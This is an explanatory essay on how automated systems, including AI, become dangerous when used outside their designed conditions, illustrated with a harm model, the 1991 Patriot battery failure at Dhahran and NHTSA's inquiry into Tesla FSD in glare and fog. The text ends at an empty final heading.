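# Reliability risks of deploying AI systems outside the conditions they were designed for

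## How a partly working system can do more harm than a broken one

Developers build and test automated systems, from aircraft autopilots to artificial intelligence (AI) programs that read medical scans or answer legal questions, for particular inputs, places, users and tasks. People also use these systems under other conditions, such as in thicker fog, on blurrier photographs or for patients unlike those in the test data, and accuracy usually drops. The harm that follows depends partly on how much accuracy drops and partly on whether the people relying on the system notice and change what they do.

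The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research on general-purpose AI, defines reliability as a system's ability to perform its intended function consistently. By that definition, a system's reliability depends on the conditions in which it is used. A lane-keeping program that is reliable on a dry motorway may be unreliable on a snow-covered country road, so its motorway test results are a poor guide to how it will perform there.

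A less accurate system can do less harm than a more accurate one, because people soon abandon a system that is plainly useless. They may keep using one that is right nine times in ten and stop checking it, and the one output in ten that is wrong then does damage that the useless system would not have done.

### Terms

The *designed conditions* of a system are the inputs, places, users and tasks for which its makers built and tested it. These conditions may be unwritten, but when engineers do write them down, mainly for vehicles, they call the statement an *operational design domain*. Driving standards define this as the operating conditions under which a given automated driving system is specifically designed to function, including weather, geography, time of day, traffic and road features. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood,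 Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose a warning when a system reaches the edge of its domain, but concede that the edge may be hard to detect and that validating such domains remains an open research question.

In systems that learn from data, *distribution shift* is a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a model and the data it receives in use. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) lists "concept shift" and "dataset shift" as other names for it. The paper divides any application into a system, a task and an environment, which helps to show where a shift comes from. A self-driving car's software can stay the same while a passenger changes the task by picking an unusual destination, or new roadworks on the route change the environment.

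*Partial degradation* is a drop in accuracy that leaves a system right often enough to seem usable. The drop may be sudden. Jensen and colleagues warn of performance "cliffs" in systems based on modern machine learning, where seemingly incidental changes cause a steep drop with little warning. After a small cliff, such as an overnight drop from 99% to 85% accuracy, most outputs are still correct, and a user who looks at a handful may see nothing wrong.

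*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) sorts 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 into a taxonomy of AI systems that do not work. Some systems were built for impossible tasks, some had engineering faults, and some came with false or inflated claims. Lack of robustness after deployment is a separate category. The cases came from a database that journalism professionals help to fill, so they are a good guide to the variety of failures but a poor guide to how often each kind occurs.

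The vocabulary for what people do with automation comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, of the Catholic University of America and the Honeywell Technology Center, distinguished four things:

- *Use* is an operator's voluntary switching on or off of automation. Trust, workload and risk all influence it, but they interact, and individuals differ so much that use is hard to predict.
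- *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground.
- *Disuse* is neglect of automation that would have helped. False alarms commonly cause it, often because designers set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition is. If the condition is rare enough, most alarms will be false even from a fairly good detector.
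- *Abuse* is the automation of functions by designers and managers without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator gets whatever tasks are left over. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

Parasuraman and Riley use "misuse" to mean relying on a system where its output is too unreliable for the task. *Overuse* is a clearer word, because in everyday speech "misuse" suggests bad intent that they did not mean. Overuse and disuse can come from the same fault. Larwood and colleagues describe an imaginary air traffic control tower where a scheduling assistant, given data at the edge of its domain, recommends landing sequences that the controller cannot make sense of in time. The controller might learn to ignore the assistant (disuse) or might accept the recommendation without understanding it (overuse).

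*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Researchers long studied it separately from complacency, which is poor monitoring of a machine that seems to be running well. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the two together and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Automation bias is one cause of overuse, but people can also overuse a machine because of a fairly sensible calculation, as described below.

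### The dangerous middle range

In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power from its outer right engine. The autopilot corrected for the resulting pull to the right until it could correct no further, and by then the crew had too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it, severely damaged. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) used the incident to argue that the automation of the day had an "intermediate level of intelligence", enough to take over work from people but too little to handle every abnormality. Norman thought designers should make it either less intelligent or more so.

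In *The valley of medium reliability*, Cook argues that a system can become more dangerous as it becomes more reliable. When satellite navigation was poor, drivers treated its directions as suggestions. When it improved a little, it became dangerous because drivers began to trust it when they should not have. After it improved a lot, it became less dangerous again. Cook compares this with flood insurance. People on flood plains buy it because their mortgage lenders insist, and people on mountain tops do not need it. The people most at risk live in between, where a flood is possible but has not happened yet.

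These are stories, and Cook's come without data. They make a valley between poor and excellent reliability plausible, but they don't show when to expect one. Some simple mathematics helps with that.

### A model of harm

Suppose that N occasions arise outside a system's designed conditions. On these occasions the system is right with probability p. People use it on a share u(p) of them, and they miss a share m(p) of its errors. Each missed error causes a loss L, and errors that people catch cost nothing. The harm is then

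H = N · u(p) · (1 − p) · m(p) · L

Both u and m depend on p because people respond, more or less accurately, to how good the system seems. A rise in accuracy therefore pulls harm in two directions. It makes errors rarer, and it may also make people use the system more and check it less. To see which effect is stronger, take the logarithm of H and differentiate with respect to p (a prime marks the derivative):

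H′/H = u′/u + m′/m − 1/(1 − p)

Harm rises with accuracy whenever u′/u + m′/m is greater than 1/(1 − p). The left side is the proportional growth in use plus the proportional growth in missed errors. The right side is the rate at which errors disappear, which rises with accuracy. At 20% accuracy it equals 1.25, so one extra percentage point of accuracy removes 1.25% of the errors, and a small increase in use is enough to cancel the gain. At 90% it equals 10, so an extra point removes 10% of the errors, and at 99% an extra point removes all of them.

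Because neither u nor m can go above 1, harm must fall towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. If use is also very low when accuracy is lowest, harm is small at both ends of the scale and peaks somewhere between. The position and height of the peak depend on the users.

The figures in the following example are invented. There are 1,000 occasions outside the designed conditions and three possible systems.

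| Accuracy | Share of occasions used | Errors made | Share of errors missed | Uncaught errors | Errors by a person alone on the same occasions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 16 | 10% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 95% | 95 | 70% | 66.5 | 19 | 47.5 |
| 99% | 100% | 10 | 80% | 8 | 20 | −12 |

When accuracy rises from 20% to 90%, errors per use fall to an eighth. But use grows more than 47-fold and the share of errors missed grows sevenfold, so about 42 times as many errors go uncaught. When accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, errors per use fall to a tenth, while use multiplied by the share of errors missed can grow by only about another fifth, so uncaught errors fall from 66.5 to 8.

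The last two columns matter because people also make mistakes without machines. The example supposes that a person working alone gets 2% of these occasions wrong. After subtracting those errors, the 20% system adds 1.2 errors, the 90% system adds 47.5, and the 99% system prevents 12. The result for the 90% system depends heavily on that 2%. Seven in a hundred of its uses end in an uncaught error, so even this mediocre system would reduce errors, and could be worth using, on a task that people alone get wrong more than 7% of the time.

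### The case for gradual decline

Many engineers would object to the example because they see gradual decline as a goal, which they call "graceful degradation" and work hard to achieve. Shelton and Koopman (2002), in *Using Architectural Properties to Model System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, describe it as a way to make systems more dependable. When a component fails, the system sheds non-critical features and preserves the critical ones, so that a small failure does not become a total one. Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, built graceful degradation of decision and control responsibilities into self-driving vehicles, along with monitoring during operation, and assessed the method in the laboratory and on a test field for parcel delivery. Larwood and colleagues even define robustness as whether performance degrades gracefully at the edge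 of the design domain or slightly outside it.

In the harm model, any accuracy a system keeps outside its designed conditions reduces harm, provided that people use it and miss its errors at the same rates however accurate it is. Suppose they use it on 95% of occasions and miss 70% of its errors. Over 1,000 occasions, 532 errors get through at 20% accuracy and 66.5 at 90%. The second figure looked bad in the table, but it is an improvement here because the comparison is with people who would have kept using a much worse system.

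In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that automatic control in process plants and flight decks can hide a failure by counteracting its effects, so that no trend is apparent until it is beyond control. The China Airlines dive two years later closely fits this description. Engineers had listed among the advantages of people over machines that human performance degrades gracefully. Bainbridge thought computers should not copy this, because it makes failure harder to monitor, and wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

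Part of this disagreement comes from the word "degradation". A system that sheds a feature in the way Shelton and Koopman describe does less, but what it still does may be as accurate as before, and a missing feature is often easy to notice. Bainbridge's objection has little force there, but a lot against a system that keeps all its features and gets more of its answers wrong. Bainbridge saw automatic shutdown as the straightforward answer where stopping is simple and cheap, but not for every machine. An aircraft in the air, for example, has to be stabilised instead. Abstention, a system's refusal to give an output, has drawbacks for the same reason.

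### The facts about users that decide it

The remaining dispute is mostly about how people would respond if the system got worse or failed. Engineers who favour gradual decline are right where people would not use a worsening system less or check it more, and would manage badly without it. Obvious failure is safer where people would notice it, stop, and do the job tolerably well by other means.

Use of an AI system may jump well before the system is as good as its user. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept an AI's recommendation or put in the effort to solve the problem alone. In a simplified version, let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong answer 0, and the saved effort λ. The person accepts whenever the AI's accuracy is higher than their own accuracy minus λ. Someone who is right 98% of the time and values the saved effort at 0.1 will hand over everything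 to a system that is 89% accurate, even if they are unbiased and know how accurate the system is. But the person who saves the effort may not bear the loss from the extra errors. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explores this problem inside organisations. In its model, workers who feel the effort of doing a task themselves delegate it to AI even in marginal cases where the organisation can expect to lose as a result.

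Checking has a similar logic, and here the result is more surprising. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives a commonly used formula in which a worker who spends effort s on checking catches a share 1 − e^(−αs) of the errors, where α stands for the worker's skill at checking. The share missed is then m = e^(−αs). Now add two assumptions: each unit of effort costs c, and the worker bears the full loss L from any missed error. A worker who wants to minimise the total cost per use will choose s to minimise

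(1 − p) · e^(−αs) · L + c · s

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − p) · m = c/(αL). The left side is the rate of uncaught errors per use, and the right side does not depend on accuracy. When the system improves, this worker therefore checks less, by exactly enough to keep that rate constant. Once the system's error rate falls below c/(αL), checking is no longer worth the effort, and further improvements do reduce uncaught errors.

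*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a formal model of the time that AI saves, also predicts that above a threshold, a better AI model does not lower the rate of escaped defects when workers judge its error rate correctly. In the harm condition, m′/m then equals 1/(1 − p), so the two terms cancel and any increase in use makes total harm rise with accuracy. Even well-informed people who bear the losses themselves can therefore put a system on the rising side of the hump.

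People who use a system outside its designed conditions often do not know how reliable it is there. Suppose a worker has learned from long experience inside those conditions that the system errs 1% of the time. Outside them it errs 10% of the time, but the worker does not know this and keeps checking as if the rate were 1%. Ten times as many errors get through as would if the worker knew the true rate. *Counting the Bandages* predicts that this kind of over-trust makes work faster but worse. The model also predicts that making outputs easier to verify (a higher α in the formula above), for instance by attaching sources or tests, lowers both escaped errors and total working time.

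Experience does not reliably correct the mistaken belief. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that a run of good interactions can make people rely on a system more than its quality warrants, and that severe failures may be too rare to reduce that reliance. The paper is a perspective article, and its curve is an illustration, not a measurement. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since someone who uses a system that is right 90% of the time has a 59% chance of seeing no errors in five uses.

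The formula may also overestimate human checkers, because it treats a rare error as no harder to spot than a common one. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where losses are high, cites research showing that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI accuracy improves. Bainbridge had earlier drawn on vigilance studies to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. These findings imply that m rises with p. Yet human checking seems to be most valuable in this same range, since *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* puts the greatest value of human oversight at the point where a system is almost good enough.

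Even when everyone stays attentive, harm can increase if use grows faster than the error rate falls. *Flow-by-Flow* gives a hypothetical example in which AI-assisted development triples the number of applications to a review agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

It is also doubtful that people always abandon a system that plainly fails. According to Raji and colleagues, the New York transit authority's pilot of face recognition had a reported error rate of 100%, and the programme went ahead anyway. Michigan's MIDAS algorithm falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. In both cases the people who chose the system were not the people it misjudged. Somebody could see the failure, but that helps little unless that person can switch the system off and has a reason to. Where institutions insist on using a bad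 tool, use stays high at every level of accuracy, and engineers are right to prefer that performance decline gradually.

Norman described a case from 1987 in which an airliner was losing fuel from one side and the autopilot corrected for the growing imbalance without alerting the crew. The second officer happened to notice an odd reading on a fuel gauge. Norman supposed that a human first officer at the controls would soon have remarked on having to correct more and more. He suggested that an autopilot could likewise report its growing corrections. Such an autopilot would have kept flying the aircraft while alerting the crew. In the harm model, this kind of feedback lowers u and m without changing p. It requires the machine to have some measure of its own difficulty. An autopilot has one in the position of the control wheel, but a program that classifies images wrongly with high confidence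 may not.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery that should have engaged the missile never tracked it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's General Accounting Office, traces the failure to a rounding error that had been growing for more than 100 hours.

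The Army used the Patriot far outside the conditions it was designed for. Its designers intended it for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2 (1,500 mph), and they expected crews to move it often and run it for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, crews generally kept it in permanent positions and used it for the first time against Scud missiles, which flew at about Mach 5 (3,750 mph).

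The Patriot's computer tracks a target by predicting where it will be next and pointing the radar at that patch of sky, called the "range gate". The system ignores objects outside it. The prediction uses the target's speed and the time of the last radar detection. The system's clock counted the time since start-up as a whole number of tenths of a second, which the computer had to convert before using it in the calculation. Its registers, a design from the 1970s, held only 24 bits. One tenth has no exact form in binary, much as one third has none in decimals, so the conversion lost a tiny amount of time for every tenth of a second counted. This error shifted the range gate in proportion to both the running time and the target's speed. Conditions in the Gulf differed most from the design in their long running times and fast targets, and the effects of the two multiplied.

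GAO gives the growth of the error:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After 8 hours the range gate had shifted by 20%, so the target was off centre and less likely to be tracked, but still inside the gate. Patriot project officials told GAO that the system would not track a Scud at a shift of 50% or more, which it reached after about 20 hours. The battery was therefore partly degraded for most of its first day and unable to track Scuds for the following three, but it kept running throughout. The crew relied on it as much at hour 100 as at hour 1. In the harm model, this means that p had fallen sharply while u and m had not changed.

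Restarting the Patriot system would have fixed the problem by setting its clock back to zero, and it took 60 to 90 seconds. The harm should be judged against what a restarted battery would have done. The Scud would still have struck if there had been no Patriot at all, but a battery restarted that morning would at least have searched the right part of the sky. If the system had stopped working entirely after 20 hours, someone would have had to restart it.

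The Army had a warning two weeks before the failure. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders had decided against attaching portable ones for fear that they might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the project office in Huntsville, Alabama, received their data showing the 20% shift after 8 hours. Officials thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for so long. They confirmed the loss of accuracy and wrote a correction, which they released on 16 February. But they did not use the Israeli figures to calculate when the system would stop tracking altogether, although the shift grew linearly and simple arithmetic would have shown that it would reach 50% after 20 hours.

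On 21 February the project office warned Patriot users that very long run times could cause a shift in the range gate, and told them that a software change was on its way, but did not specify how long "very long" was. Officials later explained that they had seen no need for more detailed guidance because they presumed no one would run a battery long enough for it to fail. The Army needed time to arrange air and ground transport in a war zone, so the battery at Dhahran still lacked the corrected software on the 25th and received it on the 26th.

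## Tesla driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

The Patriot crew at Dhahran had no way to tell that the system's accuracy was falling. Tesla's driver-assistance software is meant to recognise when sun glare, fog or dust spoils the view from a car's cameras, and to alert the driver. Since October 2024, the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating whether it does.

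### Supervised driving with cameras alone

Tesla sells its most advanced driving system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It can steer, accelerate and brake for a whole trip, but the driver must watch the road throughout and take over when it goes wrong. Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* (2026) quotes the California Highway Patrol as placing FSD at Level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, a level that requires continuous supervision. The *fallback* when the system can no longer cope is therefore the driver, whereas a driverless taxi must stop by itself.

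Teslas used to carry radar as well as cameras. In mid-2021 the company began switching to cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. In a post that Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reproduces, chief executive Elon Musk justified the switch by saying that the cameras had become so good that radar was adding more noise than signal, and that people manage to drive with eyes and a brain.

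The first reason for removing radar has some merit. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that radar can pick up stray reflections and misread objects, and software that receives conflicting readings has to decide which to trust. But radar can also measure distance and relative speed when the camera image is poor. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that Tesla's own engineers advised against removing it, though Electrek is a persistent critic of Tesla and NHTSA's public notices contain no such account.

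Radar could also serve as a check on the cameras. If radar detects an object ahead and the cameras show an empty road, the disagreement is a sign that one of them has failed. A car with only cameras has to detect bad images from the images themselves.

*Degradation detection* is a function that tries to recognise when a system's performance has dropped and to warn the driver or hand over control. Tesla developed one when it began to drop radar, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. Such a function can prevent a crash only if four steps succeed: the software recognises the bad picture, it does so early enough, the driver notices the alert, and the driver takes control. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four succeed only about two times in three.

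### Nine crashes

NHTSA opened its investigation after finding four reports of crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of glare, fog or dust with FSD on. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), and another crash reportedly injured someone. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies the car that killed the pedestrian as a 2021 Model Y and the other three as Model 3s.

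On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case, PE24031, to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Electrek describes this as the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. It typically lasts no more than 18 months, which would mean it ends by September 2027. The number of vehicles covered rose from about 2.4 million to about 3.2 million. By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, still with one death and one injury, and was looking at six recent incidents that might be related.

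NHTSA's description of the alleged defect had also changed. In 2024 the agency described it as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes it as a failure to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately. Under the newer description, a car that gets through most foggy drives without trouble could still have the defect if it doesn't detect when its view is impaired.

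In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. The agency found more crashes in material that Tesla had submitted, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla has since changed the detection system, but the public knows little about the change. Tesla filed the required report on the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update the next day. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla's own analysis found that the update, had it been installed, might have affected three of the nine crashes. It would not necessarily have prevented them, and Tesla has an interest in a favorable estimate. Nine crashes are also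 too few to measure the update's value. Even if they were a random sample of all such crashes, three in nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

The full count may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying and analysing crashes with FSD on uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. In a separate audit of late crash reports, NHTSA (2025) recorded Tesla's explanation that the delays were caused by a data collection fault, which Tesla said it had since fixed. NHTSA does not accuse Tesla of hiding crashes in either document. But if Tesla cannot reliably identify its crashes in fog, it will also find it hard to tell whether its fog detector works.

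Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is a tiny number, but it can't be turned into a useful crash rate. Nobody has published how far those vehicles drove with FSD on in glare, fog and dust, or how often people driving themselves crash in the same conditions. The crashes are evidence that the warning can fail in ordinary weather, and that it did so in several of them, but they are not enough to show that FSD is dangerous in fog. NHTSA has not determined that the cars have a safety defect.

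### The letter of July 2026

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) says that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that it was up to them to intervene. Several of the requests concern what a driver would have seen and heard.

One of NHTSA's questions is about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA wants to know why Tesla made the change and whether it studied the effect on drivers' ability to recognise that they had to act. There could be a good reason for it. If most of these alerts turn out to be harmless, a loud red one will annoy people and may teach them to ignore red alerts in general. But a driver looking out of the side window cannot see the icon and would need the chime to notice the alert.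 In the harm model, a quieter alert does not change the system's accuracy, p, but probably raises m, the share of errors that people miss. NHTSA gives only the year of the change, so it is unclear whether it was part of the update that Tesla began after reporting the fatal crash.

NHTSA also asks how long the software takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. These intervals matter because an alert one second before impact can come too late for the driver to stop, yet would count as a success in a table of correct detections. At 70 mph a car covers 31 metres a second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, travels about 117 metres before stopping. For that driver to avoid a stationary car by braking, the alert has to come at least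 3.7 seconds before the car would reach it.

The agency also asks Tesla to describe any reduced visibility conditions the system cannot recognise. It excludes conditions the car can deal with itself, such as ordinary rain (with wipers) and darkness (with headlights). For fog, smoke and glare, it asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects, compared with a clear day. If Tesla has those figures, they would amount to part of a written operational design domain for visibility.

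The request that drew the most attention is for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had already handed over. Electrek (2026) sees the request as aimed directly at the decision to remove radar. The title suggests this too, but the document is not public, and Playtech notes that the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical scenario. NHTSA's opinion is better evidence than the title because the agency has the document. It considers the document particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to what Tesla understood about the limits of driving by cameras alone. This does not show that Tesla knew removing radar was unsafe.

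NHTSA then lists 15 public statements about FSD and asks of each whether it is accurate, whether it implies more capability than the system has, and whether Tesla plans to correct it. Several bear directly on designed conditions:

- Someone posted that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions".
- Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", in reply to a video of someone using it in poor visibility while filming the road.
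- Tesla also wrote that FSD is not limited to particular highways or specific conditions and works wherever it is available.

When a driver asked whether it was now possible to text while using FSD, Musk said yes, depending on the surrounding traffic. He also shared a video of a driver making espresso on the road and leaning the seat back until the steering wheel was out of reach. Tesla's website states that FSD requires active supervision, but NHTSA observes that one page puts this in a footnote, in smaller print, beneath a headline about a car that drives for you.

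NHTSA has not ruled that any of these statements is false or shown that any driver in the nine crashes had read them. The statements still weaken the argument that drivers who use FSD in fog are going against Tesla's advice. A driver who believed them would use FSD more in bad visibility and check it less.

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer or risk penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. No answer appears to have become public by early December 2026. Any answer may stay largely private, since Tesla submitted its reply to the first round of questions with a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) for the information it had marked as confidential. There is also no sign of a recall over visibility. A chronology of Tesla investigations and recalls that Digital Trends (2026) published after a crash in October includes the March upgrade but no such recall.

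### False braking and the alarm trade-off

In the letter, NHTSA also asks about every change Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections related to reduced visibility, and the false braking they cause. For each change, it wants to know whether the number of missed detections went up.

Tesla had good reason to want less false braking. In 2022, NHTSA began investigating complaints that 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars slowed suddenly for no reason, which drivers called "phantom braking". NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts about 25,900 incidents. The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Some of the data matched the timing of Tesla's switch to using cameras alone. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. NHTSA found no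 crashes and closed the case on 29 June 2026, three days before it sent the letter.

False braking produced about 25,900 incidents and no known injuries, while missed or late warnings produced nine known crashes and a death. A company that tuned its software based on the number of complaints would therefore make it less cautious. There is no public evidence that Tesla did this with its visibility detector, but the answers to NHTSA's request should help to show whether it did.

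To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose that owners make 10,000 drives and that glare, fog or dust actually degrades the cameras on 200 of them. Engineers can choose between a sensitive setting and a lax one.

| | Sensitive setting | Lax setting |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded drives with an alarm | 190 | 120 |
| Degraded drives without an alarm | 10 | 80 |
| Good drives with a false alarm | 980 | 98 |
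| Share of alarms that are true | 16% | 55% |
| Share of drives without an alarm on which the cameras are degraded | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The sensitive setting raises a false alarm on only 10% of good drives, which does not sound bad. But there are 49 times as many good drives as degraded ones, so the false alarms swamp the true ones. In general, if b is the share of drives that are degraded, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of good drives with a false alarm, then

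share of alarms that are true = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

Here b is 0.02, s is 0.95 and f is 0.10, so 16% of alarms are true. To raise that to 90% without missing any more degraded drives, the engineers would have to cut false alarms from 980 to about 21, or 0.2% of good drives.

A driver who makes 500 drives a year, ten of them with degraded cameras, would get about 59 alarms a year under the sensitive setting, 49 of them false. Parasuraman and Riley's account of disuse predicts that the driver will stop paying attention to them. Under the lax setting, the driver would get only about 11 alarms a year, more than half of them true, and may well take them seriously. But no alarm would sound on four of the ten degraded drives, and a driver who has learned to rely on the alarm would take its absence to mean that the cameras are fine.

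Drivers can learn to ignore even true alarms, because most degraded drives end safely. Suppose that one in a hundred of these drives includes a hazard that the cameras miss. Under the sensitive setting, a driver who ignored every alarm would go more than ten years, on average, before an ignored alarm coincided with such a hazard. Under the lax setting, it would take almost 17 years. Until then, ignoring the alarm would have worked every time, so drivers are unlikely to learn from experience that it matters.

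Which setting is safer depends on how much less often drivers respond to alarms when false alarms multiply. If drivers acted on 90% of alarms under the lax setting, they would take over on 108 of the 200 degraded drives. The sensitive setting would produce more of these takeovers as long as drivers still acted on more than 57% of its alarms. Experiments on warnings are needed to measure how drivers respond, so NHTSA's request for human factors studies is as important as its request for the detector's error rates. Better software or another sensor can also improve detection, reducing both misses and false alarms.

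### The earlier dispute over Autopilot

The debate over whether to warn drivers or restrict the system began before FSD. Autopilot is Tesla's simpler system, which keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. In 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a road near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order changes, recommended in 2017 that Tesla and other carmakers add safeguards to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. In the harm model, this would reduce use (u) outside those conditions. The driver's attention matters less if the software will not start on an unsuitable road.

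NHTSA, which can press for recalls, opened its own investigation in August 2021, after 11 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The investigation ended in a recall of 2,031,220 vehicles in December 2023, on the grounds that Autopilot's controls were insufficient to prevent misuse. According to Digital Trends, Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. A software update made visual alerts more prominent, added checks, and let the car suspend steering assistance for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged.

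This remedy mainly targeted the driver's attention, and it is doubtful that it was enough. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall, citing crashes in cars that already had the update and its own tests of updated vehicles. Those crashes do not prove that the remedy failed, because it could have prevented many others. The recall made Autopilot's alerts more prominent, but in the following year the visibility alert for FSD, a different product, became less prominent.

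A Florida jury considered the same issue in August 2025. The case concerned a 2019 crash in Key Largo, where a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction at the end of a road and hit a parked vehicle, killing a young woman, Naibel Benavides Leon, and badly injuring her companion. The Tesla's driver was looking for a dropped phone. Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault, partly because pressing the accelerator had overridden Autopilot. The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and a federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

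The verdict shows that a jury can hold a manufacturer partly liable for a crash even when the driver was obviously at fault. It reflects one jury's division of blame in one case, and is not a finding about FSD or about cameras in fog.

### Tesla's case

Tesla's first defence is that the driver is in charge. Its website states that FSD's features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous", as Hindustan Times' *California man crashes into police car after falling asleep* reports, and the California Highway Patrol holds drivers to that requirement. The argument is somewhat stronger in the visibility cases, because a driver who is looking at the road can see fog and glare, unlike a hidden fault such as the Patriot's clock error.

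Drivers cannot see how well the cameras are working. FSD drives in rain and in the dark, so drivers have no simple rule for which kinds of bad weather it can't handle. The cameras may also have a worse view than the driver. Electrek describes condensation forming inside camera housings, which a driver would not notice without looking at the camera feeds. A driver whose car has handled the last twenty foggy mornings well will reasonably conclude that it can handle fog. Drivers who are told they are responsible still need to know when the cameras are impaired, and the purpose of degradation detection is to provide that information.

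Tesla's second defence is its safety record. According to its published figures, cars with its driving systems switched on travel several times as far between collisions as the average American car. It has also told the public that using FSD makes driving safer. These figures deserve serious attention, because if FSD prevents many crashes in clear weather, restricting it too broadly would lead to more deaths.

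The comparison has well-known problems. Teslas are newer than the average American car, and owners may use automation on easier roads. The figures also measure the car and its supervising driver together, so they cannot show how the software would perform with a driver who has stopped watching.

For bad visibility, the bigger problem is that overall crash rates average good and bad conditions together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of driving takes place in serious glare, fog or dust. People driving themselves have 1 crash per million miles in good visibility and 1.5 in bad, while FSD has 0.3 in good visibility and 3 in bad. Over all conditions, FSD then has about 0.33 crashes per million miles against 1.0 for people, so it looks three times as safe even though it crashes twice as often in bad visibility. The overall figure would be true and a good reason to use FSD on a clear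 day, but an owner couldn't use it to decide whether to leave FSD on in fog.

The mileage data that NHTSA has requested will not settle this either, because the agency asked Tesla to split it by month, vehicle model and driving mode but not by weather. A better test would compare crash rates with and without FSD on the same kinds of road in the same visibility. The agency does count any crash in bad visibility where FSD was on in the 15 seconds before impact, even if the driver had taken over by then.

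On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla announced a method called direct photon counting, which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes. If that is right, the method is preferable to any warning. But the claim was about glare, and the investigation also concerns fog and dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for test results, a list of the cars that have the method, and its judgement of whether the method would have improved detection in each of the crashes.

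### The Fairfield crash and the latest software

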